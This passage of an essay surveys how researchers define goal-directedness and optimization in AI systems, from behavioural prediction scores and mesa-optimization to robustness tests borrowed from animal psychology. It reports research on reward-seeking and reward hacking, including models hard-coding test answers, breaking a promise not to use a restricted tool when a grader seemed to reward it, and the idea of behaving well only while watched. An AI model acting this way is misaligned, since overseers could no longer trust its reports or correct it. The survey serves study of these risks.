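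Computing the score requires running different policies in the system's environment, so a log of past behavior is not enough. In large environments, the calculation may also take too much computation to be practical.

### The choice of baseline

A MEG of zero means that the goal predicts a system's behavior no better than random guessing. This is a sensible baseline for checking whether the system's success was luck, but it is much less useful for choosing between a goal description and a mechanistic account.

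On the cheese grid, the prediction loss is 1.39 nats per move for random guessing, 0.46 for "It wants the cheese", and zero for Rule's recipe. The goal description therefore predicts moves better than random guessing by 0.92 nats per move, but worse than the recipe by 0.46. MEG measures only the improvement over random guessing, so the score can be far above zero even when a simple mechanism predicts better than the goal description.

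The agent description of Orseau and colleagues looks less impressive when compared with their device mixture instead of random guessing. On the 66-step detour, random guessing has a log loss of 66 ln 4 = 91.5 nats. The agent description beats this by 19.5 nats but beats the device mixture by only 11.5, so simple reactions account for about 40% of its improvement over guessing. On the random path, both mixtures do worse than random guessing, which has a loss of 138.6 nats. The paper's formula still gives "device" a probability of 92%, because its only options are agent and device.

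Even the device mixture is far from the best mechanistic predictor, because its devices see only one cell ahead while the agents see the whole map. A fairer comparison would use a mechanistic predictor with the same information and computing budget as the goal description, but no goals. This comparison would be useful only when we can't simply run the network, for example because much of its future input is missing.

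*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that any measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame, and mentions predictive power as one possible way to choose between frames. Rajcic and Søgaard reject objective measurement altogether.

### A trained classifier and an exact fit

Another approach tests whether a policy looks like a product of optimization, without naming the objective. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) compares two methods of generating policies. The first picks a policy at random. The second draws a random reward function and finds a policy that does nearly as well as possible on it. A policy's goal-directedness is its probability under the second method divided by its probability under the first. The paper also tries sparse reward functions, which give rewards in only a few places, because doing well on those should require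 looking further ahead.

These probabilities are hard to calculate, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to guess which procedure produced a policy. If both procedures supply the same number of examples and the classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from optimization, the ratio is p/(1 − p) by Bayes' rule, so a policy with p = 0.8 gets a score of 4.

They tested this on 10,000 small random environments, each with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was whether the policy chose actions that kept it in the same state. Policies that the classifier rated as goal-directed did this less often and tended to keep more states within reach. This fits the idea that most goals reward keeping options open. However, a system whose goal is to stay put would look aimless by this measure.

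Xu and Rivera then fine-tuned copies of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on math problems. Some copies received a training signal from one random token (a word or part of a word) in each text, and others from every token. A classifier that read the models' internal activations could distinguish the two groups, and on a second set of math problems it placed models trained on ten tokens per text between them. The training method therefore left a detectable trace, but calling that trace goal-directedness is hard to justify. A sparse reward in a maze requires planning, whereas predicting one token of a math solution doesn't obviously require more planning than predicting all of them. And since the method doesn't identify an objective, even a very high score can't be used to predict what the system will do next.

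Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, require an exact fit, whereas the other measures require good predictions. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the full state of the world and has to act on its beliefs about it. They assume that we know a machine's internal states and how they change, and look for a way to read each state as a set of beliefs. The beliefs have to change exactly as Bayes' rule requires, and every output has to be the best action given those beliefs. If such a reading exists, the machine together with its decision problem counts as an agent.

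They build an example from a problem that the engineer Edward Sondik had already solved. The machine's state is a single number between 0 and 1, which we can interpret as its confidence that a hidden condition holds. Each input changes the number by the amount Bayes' rule requires. The machine takes one action when the number is below 0.1188 and another otherwise, which is the optimal policy for Sondik's problem. The hidden condition doesn't have to exist and the machine never receives a reward, because the interpretation only has to be consistent.

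This test is very strict because it allows only exact updating and optimal actions. A mouse that sometimes wanders away from cheese it can see would fail the test for the goal of getting the cheese. But exact fits are also too easy to find. McGregor and colleagues prove, in a related framework, that every deterministic behavior is the only optimal one for some combination of goal and beliefs. In their construction, the system believes that doing anything else would make success impossible. Even a triangle moving in circles can therefore be described as pursuing a goal perfectly.

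McGregor and colleagues present this as a challenge to attempts, such as that of Orseau and colleagues, to detect agents from their behavior. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), questions whether agents can be distinguished from devices this way even in principle. The theorem rules out any test that accepts all goals and beliefs equally. It is less of a problem for a comparison that uses prior weights, because a goal that spells out the whole behavior takes a long description and so starts with very little weight. But the distinction between agents and devices then depends on the weights, which someone has to justify. McGregor and colleagues say that their own framework cannot yet rank one reading above another.

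### Recent measures for language models

The mouse that reaches the cheese 80% of the time gets the same MEG whether it has poor eyesight or loses interest. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by asking how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

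In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, but each measurement has an error. Everitt and colleagues first test how accurately the model estimates the height of a single block, then simulate the towers it would build with that accuracy. A tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm. If the simulated towers average 17 cm and the model's actual towers average 16 cm, the model has achieved half the possible gain over random and scores 0.5. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as the simulated ones.

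Most of the eight models tested in spring 2025 scored below 1 on some tasks, often because they took too few measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1. Prompts meant to motivate the models helped only a little. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The method is still useful for prediction because it shows how wrong it would be to assume that a model will do everything it can toward its goal. It also gives negative scores to systems that do worse than random. But a score of zero still corresponds to random action, and the score depends on identifying the right abilities.

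Comparing a model's moves with the best possible moves can also miss a systematic preference. Arghal and colleagues found that rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference to GPT-OSS-20B's performance. This supports the goal description, since the model seems to respond to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout. But when the useless key was on the grid, 75% of the model's wrong moves were toward it. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Both routes are optimal, so a comparison with optimal moves can't detect the model's preference for the one with the key.

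Comparing a goal description's predictions with those of a trained model can be a stricter test than comparing them with random or optimal moves. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) reports how often different models can name an agent's goal after seeing part or all of its path. One model is built around beliefs, desires and intentions, while two baselines use the same context without that structure. With half of the path visible, the structured model was right 36.3% of the time and both baselines 31.5%. With the full path, it reached 55.6%, against 45.8% and 47.9%. The gap was wider for agents that were new to the models, at 56.9% against 43.3% and 42.8%. These differences show how much the structure improves on what trained models achieve without it. But the figures are for naming a goal, which is easier for a model built around goals, and a comparison with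 a mechanistic account would have to test predictions of the agent's next move.

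## The view that an optimizer is a kind of internal algorithm

Rule and the version of Search without walls always make the same moves, so a test based only on behavior can't distinguish them. Hubinger and colleagues instead define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a set of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. By this definition, both versions of Search are optimizers because they score sequences of moves by how quickly they reach the cheese, but Rule isn't because it doesn't do such a search.

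Definitions like this are structural because they refer to the algorithm a system runs, whereas behavioral definitions refer only to what the system does. The definition also covers things other than trained networks, such as training algorithms, which search through possible weights for ones that score well. An image classifier produced by training usually isn't an optimizer, however accurate it is.

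Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what a system is optimized to do from what it optimizes for. Training optimizes every network to do something, but the network itself may not optimize for anything. If it does, the objective it uses to score its options, called the mesa-objective, may differ from the one its programmers used in training. The objective an observer infers from the network's behavior, called the behavioral objective, may differ from both.

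Their example is a network trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. If the network searches, it might score plans by whether they end at a door or by whether they end at something red. Either would fit its behavior in training, as with the cheese and the corner. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, a network that scores plans by redness would skillfully navigate to the red objects instead of the doors. After training, the network's outputs no longer depend on the training objective, so Hubinger and colleagues expect the mesa-objective to be the better guide to its behavior under distribution shift.

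The main attraction of the structural view is that if we can find the score a network uses, we may be able to predict what it will do in conditions where nobody has watched it. But to predict this, we also need to know the rest of the algorithm. Someone who found the scoring rule in the version of Search whose simulated grid has no walls would still be wrong about where the mouse gets stuck, unless they also noticed that the walls were missing. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they assume search leads to coherent objectives, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

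### The bottle cap and the liver

This view's standard example of something that isn't an optimizer, a bottle cap, comes from the AI researcher Daniel Filan. Filan worried that people who train a network to control something might deploy an optimizer without realizing it. He wanted a definition that someone could check from the source code, ideally without running the program.

Under one definition Filan considered, a system optimizes an objective to the extent that the objective reaches much higher values than it would if the system didn't exist or did something random. A bottle cap would then count as optimizing for water in the bottle, because without the cap, or with a hole in it, the water would probably evaporate or spill. Filan thinks this is wrong, because the cap is just a rigid object and the person who designed it did the optimizing.

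A defender of the definition could also require a goal description to be simpler than the alternatives. "A rigid object of this shape" is simpler than any description of the cap in terms of a goal, so the cap would no longer count as an optimizer. Filan admits that this works for the cap but is uncomfortable with the requirement, since a real optimizer might fall short in complicated ways that are easy to predict from its source code.

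His other example is his own liver. If it were missing or behaved very differently, he would die and stop earning, so his bank balance would be much lower. Given how the rest of his body works, it is also hard to think of anything the liver could do that would make him much richer. So the definition implies that his liver is optimizing his bank balance, and the appeal to simplicity doesn't help here because the liver has no short physical description. Filan would rather say that the liver breaks down toxins, makes proteins and produces chemicals for digestion, even if that describes its behavior less precisely.

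Filan objects to calling the two objects "downstream of an optimizer" instead, even though both are products of real optimizers, a designer in one case and evolution in the other. He argues that the same comparison would put the earth's crust downstream of an optimizer for the number of Holiday Inns, since there would be far fewer of them without the crust.

These cases count against definitions that compare the world with a system to the world without it. They are much less of a problem for a behavioral definition like Alex Flint's, where the test is whether the water would get back into the bottle after a disturbance.

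After Hubinger and colleagues had made the bottle cap well known, Filan wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet developed a definition that avoids his earlier counterexamples and lets people determine from a system's mechanism whether it is an optimizer. The definition by Hubinger and colleagues does avoid them, since neither a cap nor a liver searches through options, but it is hard to check whether a trained network meets it. We know that Search searches because we wrote its program. With a trained network, someone first has to find the candidates, the scores and the step that chooses between them in the weights, and the definition gives no procedure for doing that.

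### Steering without search

Abram Demski, who had suggested the bottle cap to Filan, thought the new definition left out too much. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) distinguishes two things that people call optimization. A selection process can try any of its options, gets a score for each, and is judged only on its final choice. An algorithm that tests thousands of bridge designs on a computer and outputs the best one is doing selection. A control process gets only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, senses where its target is and adjusts its fins, and every adjustment affects where it can go next.

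The definition by Hubinger and colleagues covers selection, but it covers control only when the controller contains a search. It therefore excludes bottle caps, which have no meaningful sensors or moving parts, but also plants, which achieve complicated things in complicated surroundings although no part of them seems to represent a target. A guided missile that calculates its course from a formula would not qualify either, even if it had a model of its target's position. A chess program does qualify, because it controls the course of a real game by searching through imagined ones. Demski thinks systems become agent-like at some point before they have an internal search.

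Rule is a controller. It reads the distances, makes a move and reads them again, so it corrects if someone pushes the mouse off course. Table also corrects, as long as the cheese is in a corner. Search is a controller with selection inside it, and Demski points out that such a system can do well at one and badly at the other. The version of Search whose simulated grid has no walls is a flawless selector, because it always finds a shortest route across that grid, but it can leave the mouse pushing against a real wall indefinitely.

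The distinction matters for risk because a controller can push hard toward a bad outcome without planning. Demski expects that such a system might be severely misaligned, but that it would not plan to behave well only until its overseers stop watching. That kind of plan seems to need a search, or something close to one.

Demski could not make the distinction between selection and control exact. One attempt was that only the final result matters in selection, while every step matters in control. But evolution is a clear case of selection, and all its intermediate steps are real animals living and dying. By the end of the post, Demski considers whether selection and control might be two ways of analyzing a system, both of which suit a game-playing program.

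### Doing the work now or in advance

Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, draws the line according to when the optimizing happens. A direct optimizer does it on the spot. Given a situation s and a score U, it works out

a = argmax over a of U(s, a)

which is the action with the highest score, and it repeats the work for every new situation. An amortized optimizer pays the cost in advance, as a company spreads the cost of a machine over years of use. In the simplest case, training starts from a set of situations with good solutions a\*(s) and adjusts the weights φ of a function f to make its errors L as small as possible on average:

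φ\* = argmin over φ of E[ L(f_φ(s), a\*(s)) ]

After training, the system computes f_φ\*(s) without comparing any more options. Reinforcement learning usually has no list of good solutions, so it uses rewards to estimate how to adjust the weights. The result can still be a function that maps situations directly to actions.

Search is a direct optimizer, while Table and Rule are the kind of thing amortization produces. They differ in whether more time helps them. Suppose that walls force the mouse to take a twelve-move detour. Search will find it if given enough time to simulate about 22 million sequences. Extra time doesn't help Rule, because it has already finished its calculation.

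Millidge expects amortized systems to stay closer to their past behavior than direct optimizers do, and to be safer overall. With enough computing power, a direct optimizer can find solutions unlike anything it has done before, as a chess program can when given only the rules and a lot of time. An amortized chess player would need to see millions of games, and its behavior in a strange position would depend on how well its learned function generalizes. The comparison seems reasonable, but a system that stays close to its past behavior can still fail, as the mouse does when it goes to an empty corner.

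Many real systems combine direct and amortized optimization. AlphaGo, for example, uses learned judgments to decide which moves to search. A network trained by amortization might also learn to do direct optimization internally, which is how Millidge interprets the question of mesa-optimizers. In 2022 he thought this would be hard within a single pass through a network of that time, because the pass has a fixed length and no loops. He thought language models might also do it by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. This possibility has become more important now that models commonly write out long reasoning before they answer.

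### Re-aiming a system

Another proposal counts a system as an optimizer, without asking whether it searches, if a short change would make it score unusually well on each of a wide range of other objectives. The change has to be much shorter than a description of a new system built from scratch for the same purpose. A toaster fails because its parts are little help with anything except making toast. A chess program with a general planner passes because we can keep the planner and replace the rules and the goal. Even a program full of chess-specific tricks could pass, as long as what remains after removing them saves some work.

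This is appealing because it replaces a question about what counts as search with an experiment. But the result on the grid is awkward, because a tiny change can re-aim Rule at any of the 25 squares even though it never searches. Rule calculates its distances from the coordinates of the cheese. If we replace those with the coordinates of another square, the mouse goes there instead, and specifying one of 25 squares takes only five bits.

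Table can't easily be sent to the center, because we would have to write new moves for all 24 starting squares. That takes 48 bits, as many as writing a new list from scratch. But we can send it to any of the four corners with two bits, by giving it that corner as the cheese's location. Search is the most flexible. We can add a condition to its scoring, such as "reach the cheese without crossing the center square", and it will find a way around. Rule goes through the center on its way between opposite corners, and no change of target will make it avoid the center and still end up at the cheese.

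The outcome depends on what we count as a wide range of objectives. If four corners are enough, even Table is an optimizer. If targets on the grid are enough, Rule is one. Only Search passes if we also include conditions on the route. It seems better to treat re-aiming as a matter of degree and to say which changes we tried. The same applies to the maze network whose mouse researchers redirected by setting a single internal value. That network can be re-aimed at many spots in the maze, whether or not it searches.

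Re-aiming can distinguish Rule from the version of Search without walls, but observing their moves cannot. For someone worried about misuse or accidental changes to a system's goal, how easily the system can be re-aimed may matter more than whether it searches.

### Search by degrees

Read literally, the definition by Hubinger and colleagues may cover more than they intended. Rule has two candidate moves, one horizontal and one vertical, each with a number attached, and it takes the one with the larger number. We can exclude Rule by requiring that the numbers describe the outcomes of the moves, because Rule's numbers describe only where the mouse is now. In a large network, it would be much harder to judge whether the numbers describe outcomes. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* points out that one could even call the attention mechanism in a language model a search, since it scans many inputs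 and gives some of them more weight.

The post argues that we shouldn't expect a clear boundary between search and heuristics. A chess grandmaster with one second to move has no time to work through a tree of possible replies and relies on heuristics instead. But years of working through such trees shaped those heuristics, and the quick move often matches what a longer search would have found. Given a minute, the same player would search a few lines and rely on experience to skip the rest. Networks may similarly use a messy collection of heuristics that includes pieces of search.

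One argument for this comes from network architecture. A standard network passes its input through a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights. To run a search that repeats the same step, it would need a separate copy of that step for each repetition, and a network with n layers might manage only n steps. The weights storing those copies could instead hold many useful heuristics. The post therefore predicts that a network trained on the knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable set of items under a weight limit) won't rediscover either of the standard exact methods. It also predicts that a language model uses different internal machinery for chess and for Go, even though one search algorithm could handle both. Researchers have since looked for search algorithms inside game-playing networks and language models.

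If the graded account is right, there may be no moment at which a model starts to optimize and no single warning sign to look for. The post suggests watching for the ability to make long-term plans, since that is what would make search dangerous. But calling a network an optimizer then helps us less in predicting its behavior. If the term required a distinct part of the network that scores outcomes, we could predict a lot about what the system would do in new conditions, but we have little reason to expect a given network to be built that way. Under a looser definition, many networks qualify, and learning that one does tells us little about where its heuristics will fail.

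The requirement that an optimizer explicitly represent its objective has a similar problem when applied to people. Hubinger and colleagues present humans as mesa-optimizers that evolution produced. In their account, plants only carry out heuristics, while human brains also run goal-directed algorithms with objectives of their own, which is why people can decide not to have children. They refer to an objective function stored in the brain, but nobody has found one. Millidge says that humans have no fixed utility function. In his summary of the research, people act almost entirely from habit when a task is familiar or they are distracted, and plan when it is new and they have the energy. If an optimizer needs a fixed, stored objective, then humans, the best-known example of a mesa-optimizer, may not qualify.

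The definition works better for a single decision than for a whole person. Someone comparing three routes to the airport by travel time has a set of candidates and an explicit score, at least until they choose. By this standard, humans count as optimizers while they are deliberating. But knowing the score someone is using now doesn't tell us what they will pursue tomorrow, and the usual arguments about AI risk depend on an objective that lasts.

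### Reading a goal off the training reward

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that a network's own objective need not be the reward used in training, though people often assume it is because the objective is so hard to find. In one example, a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The reward changes the robot's weights so that whatever computation led to the action becomes more likely in similar situations. If that computation was roughly "trash ahead, so grab it", the training strengthens grabbing trash. The robot would learn to pursue the button only if computations about the button had led to its actions.

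Turner argues that training for high reward need not produce something that pursues reward, because training selects just as strongly for pursuing anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot gets a reward exactly when trash goes into the can, aiming to get trash into the can earns as much reward as aiming to get reward. Evolution also selected for passing on genes, and most people don't make that their aim. On the grid, if the programmers changed the reward after training so that reaching the cheese subtracted a point, Table, Rule and Search would all still go to the cheese.

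Turner limits the argument to methods that adjust a policy directly and don't plan with a model of the environment. He agrees that AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans to maximize its reward, would pursue reward. In a reply, *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024), Gwern says this limit isn't enough, because a simple training method can produce a network that does something more sophisticated than the method does.

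Gwern's example is a choice between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A simple network with no input learns to pull the left lever, and if the reward moves to the right one, it keeps pulling the left. A network with a memory can learn to switch if it sees the rewards it has received and the levers are swapped from time to time during training. After a swap, it might pull the wrong lever five times and then change to the other, so its behavior follows the reward with no further change to its weights.

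This refutes the idea that such training can never produce a network that pursues reward, but the network has to receive its rewards as input, and its training has to favor using them. It doesn't show that the network searches. Gwern mentions that a one-line rule could replace the network by repeating or switching the last choice depending on the rewards so far. In Demski's terms, that rule would be a controller for reward, as a thermostat is for temperature.

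Another reply to Turner is that a network that understands its situation well would get more reward by doing whatever it expects to score well than by doing the task, so training should gradually favor doing what scores well. But this pressure exists only if the two policies sometimes lead to different actions in training and the network at least occasionally tries the higher-scoring one.

Turner has since changed his mind about part of this. In December 2025 he wrote that he had overlooked how much language models already know about rewards from the text they learn from. Reinforcement learning can therefore strengthen thoughts about reward that a model already has. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a model that prefers tampering with its reward signal to completing its task. He also points out that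 a model that hard-codes the answers to a program's tests has found an unintended way to pass them, which doesn't show that it cares about reward.

The most direct evidence so far comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether changing a model's beliefs about what its grader rewards would change its behavior. The researchers trained one copy of a model on invented documents implying that graders reward one style of Python code while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers a different style. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The grader gap is the difference in how often the two copies use the first style, so if the first copy uses it 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 points. Setting the grader against another authority helps rule out the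 possibility that the documents just made one style more familiar.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning, while the gaps between other pairs of authorities stayed small. In one test of honesty, a model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. The model's belief about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept its promise much more in a late version than in an early one. As a check, they also measured a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its rewards. Its gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

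These results support Turner's point that we can't infer a network's goal from its reward function, since the early and late versions came from the same training run but responded differently to the grader. They count against his original expectation that trained networks wouldn't pursue reward strongly. They don't settle his newer prediction, because the models were following the grader's supposed preferences, not tampering with a reward signal.

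It is also unclear what the models were pursuing. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or wants it only to avoid modification. Both kinds of model would do what they thought the grader wanted during training, but only the first would have a reason to continue if they believed that nobody could modify them any longer.

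## The view that an optimizer is what still reaches its target when conditions change

Højmark and colleagues learned about the goals of OpenAI's models by changing what the models believed and checking whether their behavior changed too. Some researchers define an optimizer by this kind of test. They count a system as an optimizer if it still reaches its target when conditions change, whatever algorithm it runs. This definition is behavioral, but it covers what the system would do in altered conditions as well as what it has done so far, so a record of past behavior isn't enough to determine whether a system meets it.

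### How small a target the system hits

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky began with something simpler, the rarity of the final outcome. The method in *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) is to rank all N possible outcomes by how much the system is supposed to prefer them, then count the number k that are at least as good as the one it reached. Its optimization power, in bits, is

log₂(N / k)

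Suppose the cheese is in a corner of the five-by-five grid and we rank the squares by their distance from it. A mouse that ends on the cheese has reached the best of 25 squares, which is worth log₂ 25 ≈ 4.6 bits. If it stops one square short, three squares are at least as good as its own (the cheese's square and the two next to it), so it gets log₂(25/3) ≈ 3.1 bits.

The result depends on what we count. If the mouse starts in the opposite corner and we count routes instead of squares, only 70 of the 65,536 possible sequences of eight moves end on the cheese. The same trip then scores 9.9 bits. Yudkowsky accepts that the measure needs both a ranking of outcomes and a way of counting them.

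It is also easy to inflate the score by choosing the ranking after seeing the outcome. Any sequence of thirty coin flips scores 30 bits if we say that someone wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky's answer, which is close to Dennett's, is that we should suppose there is a mind with certain preferences only if this shortens our description of what happens and there is no better description that leaves out optimization. Inferring the preferences from behavior uses up some of our evidence, and only the rest can support the claim that there is an optimizer.

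A rare outcome can be evidence that no optimizer is present, even when the ranking of outcomes is fixed in advance. One commenter on the essay imagines knowing that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome would happen by chance only once in 1,024 tries, but an optimizer would never produce it.

If we know that a coin always lands heads, saying that it wants to land heads adds nothing. Yudkowsky thinks describing a system as an optimizer becomes useful when we can disturb it so much that we can't predict its intermediate steps, but can still predict a narrow final outcome.

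### Valleys, square roots and bottle caps

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from any of a broad set of starting states, called the basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way.

A ball in a valley counts as an optimizer because it will roll to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, even if someone knocks it sideways on the way. A barrier across the slope would stop it, but a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over. Flint therefore treats optimization as a matter of degree, which depends on how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb and how large they can be. Billiard balls in motion don't count, because moving one a few inches changes where they come to rest.

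Flint's example from software is a program that computes the square root of two. It starts with a guess x and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² = 2. If someone overwrites the guess while the program runs, later steps correct it and the final answer is the same. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change.

The code in the essay doesn't reach 1.414 from every starting guess, although Flint says that the guess can be any number. Positive guesses up to about 15 lead to 1.414, but a guess of −1 leads to −1.414, the other number whose square is 2. A guess of 100 overshoots to about −3,900 on the first step and moves further away after that. Someone relying on this program would need to know those limits as well as the target.

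Filan's bottle cap fails Flint's test. The cap keeps water in the bottle, but the water was there to begin with, so the target set is no smaller than the set of starting states. If someone moves a water molecule outside the bottle, nothing brings it back.

A reviewer of Flint's essay objects that these systems are just what mathematicians call attractors, and that "despite disturbances" adds nothing, because a system that remains in its basin of attraction after a disturbance will by definition still reach the target. The reviewer also finds the category too broad to help with thinking about AI risk, since it would include bacteria, which tend toward infection, and runaway global warming. The reviewer thinks an agent must also learn, so that it can steer many different worlds toward an outcome without knowing beforehand which one it is in.

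*Defining optimization*, a research wiki page, accepts that attractors are optimizers and treats agents as the more interesting kind. Calling an attractor an optimizer does little harm as long as we say which disturbances we mean. For example, we can reliably predict that a ball anywhere in the valley will end up at the bottom. Calling the ball an optimizer misleads only if someone then expects it to get past a barrier.

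The requirement that the target set be small is a bigger problem, because whether a set is small again depends on what we count. Flint defines optimizing systems as physically closed, and by the second law of thermodynamics the total disorder of a closed system doesn't fall. As the ball settles, its energy turns into heat in the ground, and a still ball on warmer ground has at least as many microscopic arrangements as a moving ball on cooler ground. The target set is therefore small only if we count the ball's positions and ignore the heat.

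Yudkowsky makes the same point with a switch whose position nobody knows. Forcing it into a known position removes one bit of disorder from the switch, and that bit has to go somewhere, perhaps into a photon of waste heat. We call this optimization because we care about the switch, not the photon. So anyone who applies Flint's definition to a network has to say in advance which features of the world make up the target.

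The definition also applies to a whole system, such as a mouse, its grid and the network that moves it. Flint thinks asking which part does the optimizing is often like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. Treating the system as a whole deals with Filan's liver example, but it is less helpful for predicting what the network would do on a different grid.

### Adapting when actions have new effects

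*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit meets this test, because it would probably choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The paper's example of something that is optimal by accident is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock can block the pipe as well as a valve can, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

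Their simplest example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the ground is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, compared with 0.30 for left. If either the cheese were on the left 90% of the time or the ice made the mouse slip three quarters of the time, left would be the better choice, and a mouse that knew about the change and wanted the cheese would switch.

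The same method can separate ends from means, which a high MEG score can't do. Suppose the experimenters give the mouse cheese with the same probability wherever it ends up. If it then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that a series of such experiments can identify which parts of a system make decisions and what those decisions are for. Their proof assumes, among other things, that every agent responds optimally to each change and that experimenters can make all the changes they need. Trained networks often respond imperfectly, so the method could miss a goal that a network pursues badly.

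Another difficulty is that the weights of a deployed network usually don't change. Kenton and colleagues compare such a network to a thermostat. If we replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold. The thermostat adapts only when considered together with its design process, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues similarly conclude that the reinforcement learning training process is an agent, but that the policy it produces generally isn't.

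"Generally" leaves room for networks that adapt through their inputs. Gwern's lever-pulling network does this with the rewards it sees. A language model may also read in its instructions that a command now deletes files instead of copying them, and stop using it. Its policy has changed if "policy" means how the network acts in one task given what it has already read, but not if it means the full mapping from everything the network has observed to what it does. To predict how a network will behave after a change, we need to know whether information about the change can reach the network and whether the network uses it.

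When only the training process adapts, a goal description may predict the next version of a network better than the current one. If developers block a loophole but keep the same weights, the network may just run into the block, whereas retraining it with the block in place may produce one that gets around it.

### Rats that stop pressing the lever

Psychologists have used a version of this test for decades to find out whether an animal's action depends on its expected outcome or is just a habit. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes a 1981 experiment by Adams and Dickinson in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then made some of the rats ill by injecting them with lithium chloride after they ate the pellets. Other rats had the same pellets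 and the same illness, but at separate times.

When the rats had access to the lever again, those that associated the pellets with illness pressed it less. No pellets came during this test, because otherwise the rats could have learned from fresh experience that pressing was no longer worth the effort. To press less, they had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing gives pellets and that pellets are now unpleasant, whereas a rat that presses from habit has no reason to stop. Psychologists call this method outcome devaluation.

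The other standard test breaks the link between the action and its outcome. As the review *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes it, the animal starts to receive the reward whether or not it presses the lever. If it presses less often as a result, it must have been keeping track of what pressing achieves.

A failed devaluation test is harder to interpret than a passed one. Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for a sugar solution. Half the rats got the lithium injection right after drinking the solution, and half got it six hours later, too late to put them off the taste. The next day, with no solution available, the rats injected right after drinking performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as often. In another experiment,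 rats that had tasted the solution again after the illness cut back on the first action too.

Balleine and colleagues conclude that the first action depends on the value the rat has experienced, so the rat has to taste the solution to learn that it is now unpleasant. They attribute the drop in the second action to a simpler learned association with the reward. So a rat can fail the test because it doesn't yet know that the outcome has changed, and it can pass for a reason that has little to do with weighing consequences.

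The amount of training a network has had doesn't reliably show whether it has only habits, so we still need to run the test. Devaluing a reward often changes behavior early in training but not after long practice. However, *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that rats pressing a lever for alcohol still responded to devaluation after at least 100 sessions. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) found in three experiments that people with three extra days of practice adjusted to a changed link between action and outcome as fully as those with less practice.

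### Habits that look like plans

Researchers also use the two-step task to look for planning over hundreds of choices. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes a simplified version in which the subject chooses action A or B. A leads to state a on 80% of trials and to state b on the rest, and B does the reverse. One state gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials.

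The informative trials are those with an unusual transition. Suppose the subject chooses A, lands in b and gets a reward. A subject with a simple habit of repeating whatever action came before a reward would choose A again. A planner would infer that b is probably the good state at the moment and switch to B, the usual way to get there. Researchers have therefore treated switching after such trials as a sign of planning.

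Akam and colleagues simulated a subject that switches in the same way without predicting anything. It follows a lookup table with four entries: after a reward in a, choose A; after a reward in b, choose B; after no reward in a, choose B; after no reward in b, choose A. This works because the place where the last reward appeared is a good clue to which action will be rewarded next. The effect of earlier trials distinguishes this subject from a planner, because its choices depend only on the previous trial, while a planner's also reflect earlier ones.

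A more elaborate habit is much harder to detect. It keeps a running estimate of which state is currently better and has a fixed response to each possibility. In the simulations it was rewarded about as often as the planner, which got a reward on 64.9% of trials, compared with 59.4% for the simple habit. Akam and colleagues could tell the elaborate habit from the planner by checking which model fitted the choices better, but they had ten sessions of 10,000 trials each, while people in the original experiments typically did about 200 trials.

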